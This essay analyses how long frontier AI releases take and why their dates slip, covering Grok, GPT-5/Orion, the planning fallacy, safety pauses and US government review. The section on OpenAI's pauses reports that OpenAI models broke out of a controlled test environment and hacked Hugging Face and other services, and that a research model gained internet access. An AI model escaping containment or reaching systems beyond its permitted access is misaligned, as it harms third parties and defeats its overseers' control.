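| Mid-June | first target for a public release |
| June 28 | Musk announced a private test at SpaceX and Tesla |
| July 8 | public release outside the European Union |
| Mid-July | expected release in the European Union |

Sources disagree on when Musk announced the base model. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* puts the announcement in late May, while Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) dates it to June 5. Going from base model to public release therefore took between five and six weeks. Musk disclosed the base model only after it was finished, so outsiders can't time the earlier stages this way.

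Several stages overlapped in those weeks. Reinforcement learning was still improving the model when SpaceX and Tesla staff began using it, and the public release came only ten days after that test was announced. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the first customers got the model through SpaceXAI's developer console, its programming tool and the code editor Cursor. Customers in the European Union had to wait for access.

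GPT-5.5 took about a month from the end of training to release, so five or six weeks looks normal for 2026. Some older models took much longer. GPT-4 took seven months, and OpenAI released the full version of o1 twelve weeks after its preview, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. Two recent cases are limited evidence, but an outsider who learns that a base model is ready should now expect a release within a couple of months. Staged access adds little time, only days for GPT-6 Astra.

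### A new model every two months

Suppose each of a company's models needs six months of experiments and data work, then two months each for pretraining, post-training, and testing and release. Each model takes a year, but the company starts a new one every two months.

| Model | Experiments and data | Pretraining | Post-training | Testing and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January–June | July–August | September–October | November–December |
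| B | March–August | September–October | November–December | January–February |
| C | May–October | November–December | January–February | March–April |

Customers see a new model at the end of December, February and April. The number of projects under way at once is

projects = development time ÷ release gap

which here is 12 ÷ 2, or six. OpenAI's projects clearly overlap too, since it had already pretrained a better base model while GPT-6.2 was its newest product.

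All three models in the table use the same pretraining cluster, and A's pretraining ends just as B's is due to start. If a fault adds a month to A's pretraining, A and every later model come out a month late, with A at the end of January, B at the end of March and C at the end of May. If the extra month came in A's testing instead, and B had its own testers, B would still come out on time, only a month after A.

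The shared cluster also limits how often a company can release a new base model. If each one occupies a cluster for a certain time, then on average

gap between new base models ≥ time on the cluster ÷ number of clusters

With one cluster and the 193-day run from earlier, the company can produce a new base model at most about twice a year, no matter how many researchers it hires. Two clusters would halve the time between models but double the cost.

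A company can still release more often by reusing a good base model, which lets the next few releases skip pretraining, the slowest shared stage. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5. Those gaps of 56 and 28 days are too short for a major pretraining run, so these models must have shared a base or come from overlapping projects. According to TokenFeed's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Finds AI's Pace Surprisingly Slow, Promises to Fix That*, GPT-5.5 should serve as the base for a series of reasoning models, as GPT-4o did.

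Delaying pretraining may delay releases much more than it slows research. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues.

In June, Musk said SpaceXAI would release a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of 2026, a more ambitious plan than the one in the table. If each model needed three months of pretraining, SpaceXAI would have to keep three large runs going at once. It also rents the capacity it used for Grok 4.5 to Anthropic and Google, and Axios notes that the company may have to choose between that income and its own models. Its choice could lengthen its own schedule if it rents the chips out, or its rivals' schedules if it keeps them for Grok.

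## Why announced release dates slip

SpaceXAI did not keep to Musk's plan for a new model every month. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reports that Musk said on September 14, 2026, that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week. The model was still in testing in early December. Other developers have missed dates by much more.

The slip is the difference between the first date given for a release and the actual release date. The table lists five models that were released late or not at all, then three that were released on time or early.

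| Model | First date, and where it came from | What happened | Slip | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Orion | mid-2024, Microsoft's expectation | came out as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025 | about 8 months | weak training runs, too little data |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | end of 2024, Anthropic | never came out under that name | no end date | too weak for its size and cost |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025, Meta's internal target | Meta previewed it, then shelved it | no end date | too little improvement |
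| DeepSeek R2 | early May 2025, press report of DeepSeek's plan | no model of that name in 2025 | at least 8 months | trouble with Huawei chips, slow data labelling |
| Grok 5 | end of 2025, Musk | not out in early December 2026 | more than 11 months | probably a software rewrite |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | end of 2024, Anthropic | came out on November 4, 2024 | none | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024, Google | first version on December 11, 2024 | none | – |
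| GPT-5.2 | later in December 2025, OpenAI's internal plan | came out on December 11, 2025 | early, by up to three weeks | competition from Gemini 3 |

Orion is the best documented of these. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* reproduces much of a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report, which says that OpenAI had been working on GPT-5 since it released GPT-4 in March 2023. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. Orion came out eight months late, as GPT-4.5, and the model named GPT-5 came out thirteen months late, on August 7, 2025. According to Epoch AI, some outsiders had hoped for GPT-5 as early as November 2023, 21 months before its release, but OpenAI had never promised that date.

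In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it would release Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". It released Haiku, the smaller model, on time but never released Opus. Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash also met its December date, while the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro followed in February 2025, and only as an experimental version. Four models are a small sample, but large models have more ways to go wrong and developers have less experience building at that size, which would explain why larger models might slip more.

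Revised release dates tend to be more accurate than first ones. By late 2024, OpenAI expected to release Orion early the next year, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, and it did. Vague dates are also easier to meet. On February 12, 2025, Altman said GPT-5 would arrive in "weeks/months", Kahn reports, and it arrived 25 weeks later.

### Fifteen months of dates for Grok

Musk gives dates more often than the heads of other leading developers, so the Grok models allow a fuller check.

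| When Musk gave the date | Model | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 5 | by the end of 2025 | missed |
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 | first quarter of 2026 | missed |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.5 | late May | about six weeks late |
| By early June 2026 | Grok 4.5 | mid-June | about three weeks late |
| By July 8, 2026 | Grok 4.5 | July 9 | on time |
| Late July 2026 | Grok 4.6 | around August 7 | moved to the following week |
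| August 4, 2026 | Grok 4.7 | August 25 to September 1 | two to eight weeks late |
| By mid-September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | September 12 | missed |
| August 4, 2026 | Grok 5 | by the end of 2026 | open |
| November 10, 2026 | Grok 5 | January or February 2027 | open |

The earliest date for Grok 5 comes from Kanchwala (2025), in *Elon Musk Claims Grok 4 Better Than ChatGPT-5*, and the first-quarter plan comes from 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The late-May date for Grok 4.5 is less certain because it rests on BestHub's account of a roadmap Musk posted in April. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) contains the only date that was met. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*, reported the August 7 date. Musk gave the August 4 dates on an earnings call, and SpaceX (2026) published the transcript. The slip for Grok 4.7 is a range because the model was still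 not out on September 14 but was among the company's recent launches by October 24.

Seven of the eight announced release dates that have passed were missed, though Grok 4.6 had apparently slipped by only a few days. The only date met was announced one day ahead.

Grok 5's expected release has hardly come any closer. In August 2025 Musk expected the model within five months. A year later he again expected it within five months, and in November 2026 he said perhaps two or three. Over the 459 days between the first and last of these statements, the outer limit of his estimate moved back by 406 days. A stated wait is of little use for predicting a release when the target date moves back almost as fast as time passes.

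Models due sooner slipped by less time, but their delays were still large relative to the original schedules. Grok 4.5 took about twice as long as the April roadmap allowed. Grok 4.7 took at least one and a half times as long as Musk told investors, and Grok 5 has already taken more than three times as long as he first said.

### What went wrong

Most of the late models were not good enough when they were due. Finishing a training run is easier to schedule than finishing a model, because nobody can say beforehand how good the result will be. OpenAI executives were to decide, largely by feel, whether Orion deserved the name GPT-5. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Orion already matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. But the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, so a forecast based on that early result would have been much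 too optimistic.

Cost makes the standard harder to meet. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* attributes the delay of Claude 3.5 Opus to performance that fell short for its size and cost. OODA Loop's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* summarises a similar judgement about Orion, that it was better than OpenAI's existing models but not by enough to justify the cost of running it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release.

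A failed training run is a much bigger setback than a bug. OpenAI did at least two large runs for Orion, and both fell short. Such a run can last six months and cost about half a billion dollars in compute. If a run takes T months and has probability p of producing a good enough model, a developer that starts again after each failure needs T/p months on average. If T is six and p is one half, the average is a year, although the most likely outcome is success after six months. One extra six-month run would explain most of Orion's eight-month slip, if the runs did not overlap.

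OpenAI's researchers also decided that the public internet did not have enough varied, high-quality data for Orion. Pretraining on text from other models made Orion too similar to them, so OpenAI hired people to write new code and solve mathematics problems, explaining their reasoning as they went. This is very slow, since a thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would produce about 6.7 million tokens daily, at three words to every four tokens, and would need five months to reach a billion. GPT-4 was trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens. Material like this can improve the parts of a model that need it most, but it can't make up for a shortage of a trillion tokens, and a schedule that depends on it will be long.

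Software changes delayed the Grok models. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI rewrote its reinforcement learning and inference software in C and C++, and that Musk gave this as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer. The team also extensively changed its fine-tuning examples. According to 新智元, the rewrite covered pretraining too and took six to eight months. That is long enough to account for much of Grok 5's delay, though Musk seems to have linked the rewrite only to Grok 4.8. A rewrite may still be worthwhile, since every later model can use the faster software.

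Small mistakes can also delay a release by weeks. Grok 4.7 missed its September 12 release date, possibly because its developers had penalised long answers too heavily during reinforcement learning, IT之家 reports. The model had learned to stop too soon on hard tasks and to check its work carelessly. A fault like this shows up only after much of the training is done, and the developer then has to change the setting and repeat some of the training.

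Hardware problems delayed DeepSeek's R2 model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the company ran into persistent technical problems even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and R2 missed its May release date. A chip shortage can also delay the release of a finished model. OpenAI first released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month and made others wait until the following week, because it lacked the capacity to serve them all.

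Staff departures can also delay a release. More than two dozen senior staff and long-serving researchers left OpenAI in 2024, including its chief scientist and its chief technology officer. It is hard to say how much time OpenAI lost as a result, and a company with more staff than good ideas for them to work on might lose very little.

A rival's release can turn an adequate model into an inadequate one. Musk had promised investors that Grok 5 would be "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. A promise like that becomes harder to keep with every month of delay. Suppose a model is D points below its target on some capability scale, its developer can raise it by r points a year with more post-training, and the best rival improves by g points a year. The time needed to catch up is

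D / (r − g)

The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year. If a model is 4 points below the best score and its developer can improve it at 30 points a year, it would reach today's best score in seven weeks but need three months to catch up with the rising best score. At 18 points a year, catching up would take a year, and at 14 it would never happen. In November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 would not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and said Grok 5 should, but Grok 5 may have to compete with a better model than Opus 5.5 by the time it arrives.

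Competition can also bring a release forward. The Verge reported that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December 2025 because of Google's Gemini 3. A developer can do this when its model is nearly finished and only needs polish, but not when the model is still well short of its target.

### When the model never comes

Some models never come out under the announced name because the developer drops the project or releases it as something else. SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and was using it internally to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei later denied that a larger model had played any part in training Sonnet. The next Opus model Anthropic released was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

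DeepSeek released an improved version of R1 in May 2025, the month R2 was due. In August it released V3.1, a single model that could answer either directly or after reasoning. Meta had stopped running new tests on Behemoth by July, according to The New York Times.

These outcomes make averages misleading. If three models are each released two months late and a developer abandons a fourth, the average slip is two months, but that figure excludes the one model in four that customers never received.

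A developer that drops or delays a model may still be making progress. Anthropic released a better Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 while Claude 3.5 Opus was still unreleased, and OpenAI released o1 while Orion was late. This is partly why release dates for named models can be too early even when forecasts of overall progress are too slow. Overall progress can come from any of several projects, but meeting a release date depends on one particular project succeeding on schedule.

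### The planning fallacy

People set dates too early even when they have no reason to exaggerate. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction: Biases and Corrective Procedures* (1979). They distinguished information about a particular project from information about how similar projects turned out. Planners imagine each step of their own project going more or less as intended. They leave out any particular mishap because it is unlikely, but so many are possible that at least one usually happens. Knowing that their earlier projects ran late often doesn't help, because they treat each past delay as a special case.

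Kahneman later described a team of his own that was writing a school textbook. Its members expected to finish in one and a half to two and a half years. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had made the same optimistic estimate as everyone else a few minutes earlier. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

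Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would submit them. The students also predicted their submission dates if everything went as well as it possibly could, and if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

| | Average number of days | Share of students who finished by then |
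|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 11% |
| Prediction | 33.9 | 30% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | – |

The average student took 1.6 times as long as predicted, and only about half finished by their own worst-case date. A developer's pessimistic release date may therefore still be too early.

In further experiments by the same researchers, students who thought aloud while predicting when they would finish talked mostly about their plans and hardly at all about past delays. People predicting when someone else would finish paid more attention to possible obstacles and were not overly optimistic. Outside forecasters should therefore be more accurate than insiders, but the outsiders who expected GPT-5 in 2023 were further off than Microsoft.

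Orion's delay was similar in size. If Microsoft already expected the model by mid-2024 when work began in March 2023, the plan allowed about 475 days. The project took 716, or 1.5 times as long. The close match with the students is probably a coincidence, since it isn't clear when Microsoft formed its expectation. A frontier model is also a much less familiar project than a thesis, and may well be more prone to the fallacy, because each large run is bigger than any before it and the team can easily persuade itself that old delays don't apply.

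### How a reasonable plan adds up to an early date

A schedule can be too early even if every estimate in it is sensible. Suppose a release depends on five steps, such as getting the chips, preparing the data, pretraining, post-training and testing. Each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and the steps are independent. The chance that all five finish on time is

0.8⁵ = 0.33

or about one in three. For an even chance that all five are on time, each would need to be 87% reliable, and for a 90% chance each would need to be 98% reliable. Work done side by side is vulnerable in the same way. If a developer trains three specialist versions in parallel and each is 80% likely to be ready on time, it can start combining them on schedule only about half the time.

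In practice, the steps aren't independent, because a shortage of chips or the loss of a key engineer can delay several at once. This dependence makes it more likely that every step finishes on time, up to a limit of 80% if all five always succeed or fail together. It also makes the bad outcomes worse, because more steps are late at the same time.

A late step delays everything that has to wait for it. Finishing another step early often doesn't make up for the delay, because the next team may be busy or the cluster may not be free.

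The lengths of the delays matter as well as their number. A step that usually takes two months can't take much less, but it can take far more. Suppose the possibilities for each of the five steps are as follows.

| Length of the step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% |
| 3 months | 25% |
| 6 months | 15% |

Two months is the most likely length for every step, so a planner who adds up the most likely lengths gets ten months. But the average length of a step is 0.6 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 6, or 2.85 months, and averages add up, so the five steps take 14.25 months on average. The project takes ten months only if every step takes two, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or 8%. Half the time it takes 14 months or more, and there is about a one in six chance that it takes at least 18. The planner's total is too low because adding the most likely length of each step generally doesn't give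 the most likely length of the project.

Project planners often describe durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The ratio of the average duration to the most likely one is then

average ÷ most likely = e^(1.5σ²)

With σ at 0.5, the average duration is 1.45 times the most likely one. Work planned from the most likely durations would therefore take 45% longer than planned on average, however many steps it had. This value of σ is only an illustration, but it is modest, since it puts about two thirds of outcomes between 0.6 and 1.6 times the median.

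### Honest mistakes and useful exaggeration

Developers also have reasons to name early dates. Investors pay for expected models as well as existing ones. According to Slashdot's extracts, OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in October 2024 rested largely on Altman's prediction that GPT-5 would be a significant leap. Rivals were offering OpenAI's researchers millions of dollars to leave, and the promise of a major release soon gives researchers a reason to stay. A customer may also delay signing with a competitor if it expects the developer to release a better model next month.

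Companies risk fairly little by announcing a date they then miss. SpaceX opened its August call with a warning that results could differ materially from its predictions, and US law largely protects companies that label their forecasts and give such warnings. But missing a date damages the speaker's credibility, and promising a better model soon can lead customers to delay buying the current one. These drawbacks may be why other developers give fewer dates than Musk does.

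It is hard to tell from outside whether a company exaggerated a release date or misjudged it. Exaggeration should appear mainly in public statements, while honest error should affect private plans too. Meta missed its internal April 2025 target for Behemoth. Microsoft's expectation for Orion was also private, though OpenAI may have wanted to impress Microsoft, its largest investor. These cases suggest that honest error is enough to produce long delays.

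Musk's record is mixed. At a conference in November 2025, he told investors that Grok 5 would come in 2026, three months after saying it would come in 2025. But on the August call he gave a slightly later date for Grok 4.6 than he had in late July, the opposite of what one would expect if he saved his most optimistic dates for shareholders. He has also been quick to criticise his own models. In November he said that Grok 4.8 in its current state did not impress him, according to EconoTimes. Grok also probably has a limited effect on SpaceX's finances. The AI business brought in $2.6 billion of the company's $7.8 billion revenue in the second quarter, and $1.6 billion of that came from new contracts to rent out compute. General overconfidence seems a better explanation for most of his dates than an attempt to mislead investors, but the dates are unreliable in either case.

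The two explanations also overlap. Buehler, Griffin and a colleague found in 1997 that people expecting a tax refund were more over-optimistic about how soon they would file their returns than people who weren't. Wanting to finish early had made honest predictions worse. An executive with billions of dollars depending on a release could believe every date they announce and still be biased by the money.

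### Whether late models only attract more attention

Journalists write about a late model for months but about a punctual one for only a day, so the famous cases make delays look more common than they are. Suppose a company releases 20 models in a year and gives dates for eight of them, and four of the eight come late. If 90% of the late models and 20% of the punctual ones get a news story about their timing, the average will be 3.6 stories about late models and 0.8 about punctual ones. A reader going by those stories would conclude that 82% of models are late, when the true share is half of those with dates and a fifth of all releases.

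The choice of which early date to measure from adds to the effect. People look for old promises mainly when a model is late, and a thorough search turns up the most optimistic one. GPT-5 came out 21 months later than outsiders had hoped, but hardly later than Altman indicated in February 2025.

Many releases never had a public date, and a model that appears without warning may have missed several internal deadlines. Outsiders learned of the dates for Orion and Behemoth only from leaks. Dividing the handful of well-known delays by the 67 flagship releases in Segreto's count would therefore not give a reliable rate of delay. Because of selection, the well-known cases can make delays seem either rarer or more common than they are.

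Musk's dates are less exposed to this problem because he announces so many before anyone knows how they will turn out. All four Grok models in the table came out later than their first announced dates. If a first date were equally likely to be too early or too late, all four would be late one time in 16. This suggests that his first dates tend to be too early, but the sample is small and comes from one unusually optimistic speaker, and the press still chose which of his statements to report.

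The pairs of models from Anthropic and Google are a better guide to other companies, because the two models in each pair had the same developer and nearly the same deadline, and only the smaller one was on time. Together with the thesis experiment and the arithmetic of skewed steps, they suggest that the first release date for a large new model is probably too early if it is announced months ahead. There is much less reason to expect a delay when a company announces a point release a week ahead, and there is no good evidence on how often developers miss unannounced dates.

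## Allowing for safety pauses and government review

Some models arrive late because a developer or a government holds them back. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for safety reasons, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models it had released.

| Delay | Dates | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | 19 days | availability of its two most advanced models |
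| OpenAI's first pause | after a security incident in July 2026 | two weeks | some training |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | still on hold in late August 2026 | not published | that run |
| OpenAI's second pause | September 20 to October 1, 2026 | 11 days | training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November 2026 to January 2027 | at least six weeks | pretraining of its next model |
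| Anthropic's hold on releases | announced November 30, 2026 | no end date | general release of new frontier models |

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, then resumed smaller runs. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on August 26 that the largest planned run was still on hold.

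The two-week figure understates the effect on research. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays for frontier research.

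A separate problem slowed work on Astra, the model that became GPT-6. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general instruction. Under its own rules, the company had to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

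OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. That was 56 days after its previous release, which matched its average gap between releases over the preceding year. The delays therefore had no visible effect on OpenAI's release dates. However, GPT-6 might have come out a little sooner without them, and the run on hold may have been meant for a later model.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI makes this a firm rule, every schedule will need an extra step.

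### Anthropic's delay, hold and waiting period

Amodei announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues.

Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Because the pause ends only when the filters are good enough, a schedule needs to estimate the chance of release by a given date as well as the length of the pause. If the filters had a 10% chance of becoming good enough each week, the average wait would be ten weeks, but the chance of a release within seven weeks would be about even. The 10% is only an illustration, since outsiders don't know how close the filters are to being good enough.

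The third measure is an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into more capable models. This need not delay that model's release, but it could slow later models.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland's median estimate is that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

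A much simpler calculation than the group's own shows how much it matters that other research continues. If progress continues at a fraction s of its normal speed during a delay of D days, the developer falls behind by

postponement = D × (1 − s)

| Speed of progress during the delay | Postponement from a 42-day delay |
|---|---|
| 0% (all work stops) | 42 days |
| 50% | 21 days |
| 80% | 8 days |
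| 94% | 2.5 days |

On this calculation, a postponement of two to three days means progress continues at 93–95% of its normal speed. That is possible if Anthropic keeps running experiments, improves its existing base models through post-training and uses the idle pretraining chips for other research. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 without a better base model.

The delayed run can also use whatever researchers discover in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance threefold each year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 13% more out of the same chips.

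Other assumptions would make the postponement longer. The next model would have helped with research, and that help now comes later. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If that slowed progress to 80% of its normal speed, the postponement would be about eight days.

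A short wait for every model can have more effect than one long delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

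Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six such waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue during them.

As a general policy, restricting only pretraining has similar limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that a limit on pretraining loss would be worth having but less effective than other ways of slowing progress.

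All these estimates are about when AI reaches some level of capability, not when a particular model comes out. An analyst estimating the release date of the model that Anthropic delayed should start from six weeks.

### Review by the US government

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

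Companies had good reason to treat the framework as more than voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this a licensing system in practice.

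Little else about the framework is public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't check how long a review usually takes, which models need one or what would make the government object.

A 30-day government review could delay a model's release by anywhere from zero to 30 days. GPT-5.5 was released about a month after its training ended, so the review would have fitted into that month if the government had received the model as soon as training ended. If reviewers had to wait for the final version, most of the 30 days would be added to the release time.

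A fixed-length review lengthens the gap between releases only once, when it first applies. Withdrawing a model does more damage because it interrupts sales while the model is new. A typical frontier version loses half its share among app developers in twelve weeks, and Anthropic's two models were unavailable for almost three weeks.

The rules could become stricter. Amodei proposes legislation that would let the government block releases and internal training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

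### When a delay moves the release date

Suppose a model needs 16 weeks of pretraining, 8 of post-training and 4 of testing, and the developer delays the start of pretraining by six weeks. The effect on the release date depends on what else the release has to wait for.

| What else the model needs | Release without the delay | Release with the delay | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | week 28 | week 34 | 6 weeks |
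| New chips for pretraining, due in week 4 | week 32 | week 34 | 2 weeks |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning, ready in week 22 | week 34 | week 34 | none |

If nothing else is holding up the work, the delay postpones the release by its full length. If the chips aren't due until week 4, pretraining could not have started before then, so the delay adds only two weeks. If the reinforcement learning tasks take 22 weeks to prepare, a base model finished in week 16 would have sat unused for six weeks anyway, so the delay does not postpone the release.

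Planners call this spare time slack. The release slips by

slip = delay − slack

or not at all if the slack is longer than the delay. Slack helps only if the other work continues. If the developer also stopped preparing the reinforcement learning tasks for six weeks, the release in the last row would move to week 40.

Amodei describes the delay as a real sacrifice, but another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't check without Anthropic's original schedule. Six weeks is the safest starting estimate of the slip, with some chance that it is much smaller.

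Release forecasts should also allow for pauses that nobody has announced yet. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of the year up to December 5. If that rate continued and every pause delayed the release, a six-month project would take about two weeks longer. This estimate is weak because it relies on one company's record over one year, but it is better than assuming no delay.

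### What six weeks cost

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion is about $7.8 billion every six weeks. Delaying a model puts only a small part of that at risk, because existing models stay on sale and the developer loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought.

A pessimistic estimate assumes that all of Anthropic's growth comes from new models, so a six-week delay leaves revenue flat at $68 billion a year for those six weeks. The table shows the gross profit lost over a year under this assumption. Anthropic's gross margin isn't public, so the table uses the 60% that Zhang and colleagues assumed for model developers.

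| Quarterly growth without the delay | Sales catch up over the next six weeks | Sales stay six weeks behind all year |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $0.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 47% | $0.9 billion | $15 billion |

A delay would cost $15 billion only if revenue grew 47% every quarter for a year and all of that growth depended on the delayed model. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers using its models more, so a cost between a few hundred million dollars and $3 billion is more plausible. At a 30% margin, all these figures would halve. The loss would also come later, when the delayed model would otherwise have gone on sale.

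Whether sales catch up depends on competitors. At the decay rate measured on OpenRouter, a model released six weeks late with no improvements starts with about 31% less market share than it would have had. Better training methods would recover some of that share, and large customers switch providers much more slowly than OpenRouter's customers do.

Chips left idle by a delay cost less than the lost sales. Renting 100,000 chips for 42 days at $2 an hour each costs about $200 million. Anthropic was so short of compute in the third quarter that it could probably use the idle chips to serve customers.

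### Why the time may be worth it

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced so fast since about the summer that developers must slow down so their work on preventing harm can keep up.

Shareholders could benefit too. A delay pays for itself if

reduction in the chance of a serious accident × loss from the accident > cost of the delay

Anthropic's stock-market listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. An accident that destroyed a tenth of that value would cost shareholders $150 billion, so a delay costing $2.5 billion would be worthwhile for them if it cut the chance of such an accident by 1.7 percentage points. The case for delay is stronger if harm to other people is counted. Nobody can measure how much a delay would reduce the risk, so the calculation shows only how large the reduction would have to be.

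The estimate of two to three days barely weakens this argument, because Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Those improvements can make the model safer even if equally capable AI arrives on almost the same date.

A stronger objection is that other developers may keep going. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how companies might all be safer if they slowed down together, but each risks falling behind if it slows down alone. Anthropic's delay put it at less of a disadvantage because OpenAI, its closest rival, had also lost at least 25 days of some of its most important work to its own pauses.

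Lifland doubts that short delays are enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that temporary pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing. Predictable rules would also make release dates easier to forecast, because analysts could add known delays to their forecasts in advance.

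## Forecasting the next release and scoring the forecast

Anthropic has said when it plans to start pretraining its next model, but not when it will release it. A forecaster can still work out a range of dates with probabilities:

1. Define what will count as the release.
2. Collect past gaps between comparable releases.
3. Drop the gaps that are shorter than the time already elapsed.
4. Build a schedule from the stages that remain.
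5. If the developer has announced a date, lengthen the stated wait in line with its past slips.
6. Combine the results, giving most weight to the best evidence, and allow for the chance that the model never comes out.
7. Write the forecast down, and revise it when new evidence arrives.

### What counts as a release

Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and released a model of the same class to all customers on June 9 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A US government order made that model unavailable three days later, and access returned on July 1. A forecast that the public would have such a model by June 30 would therefore be scored as correct if the question meant "released by June 30" and incorrect if it meant "available on June 30".

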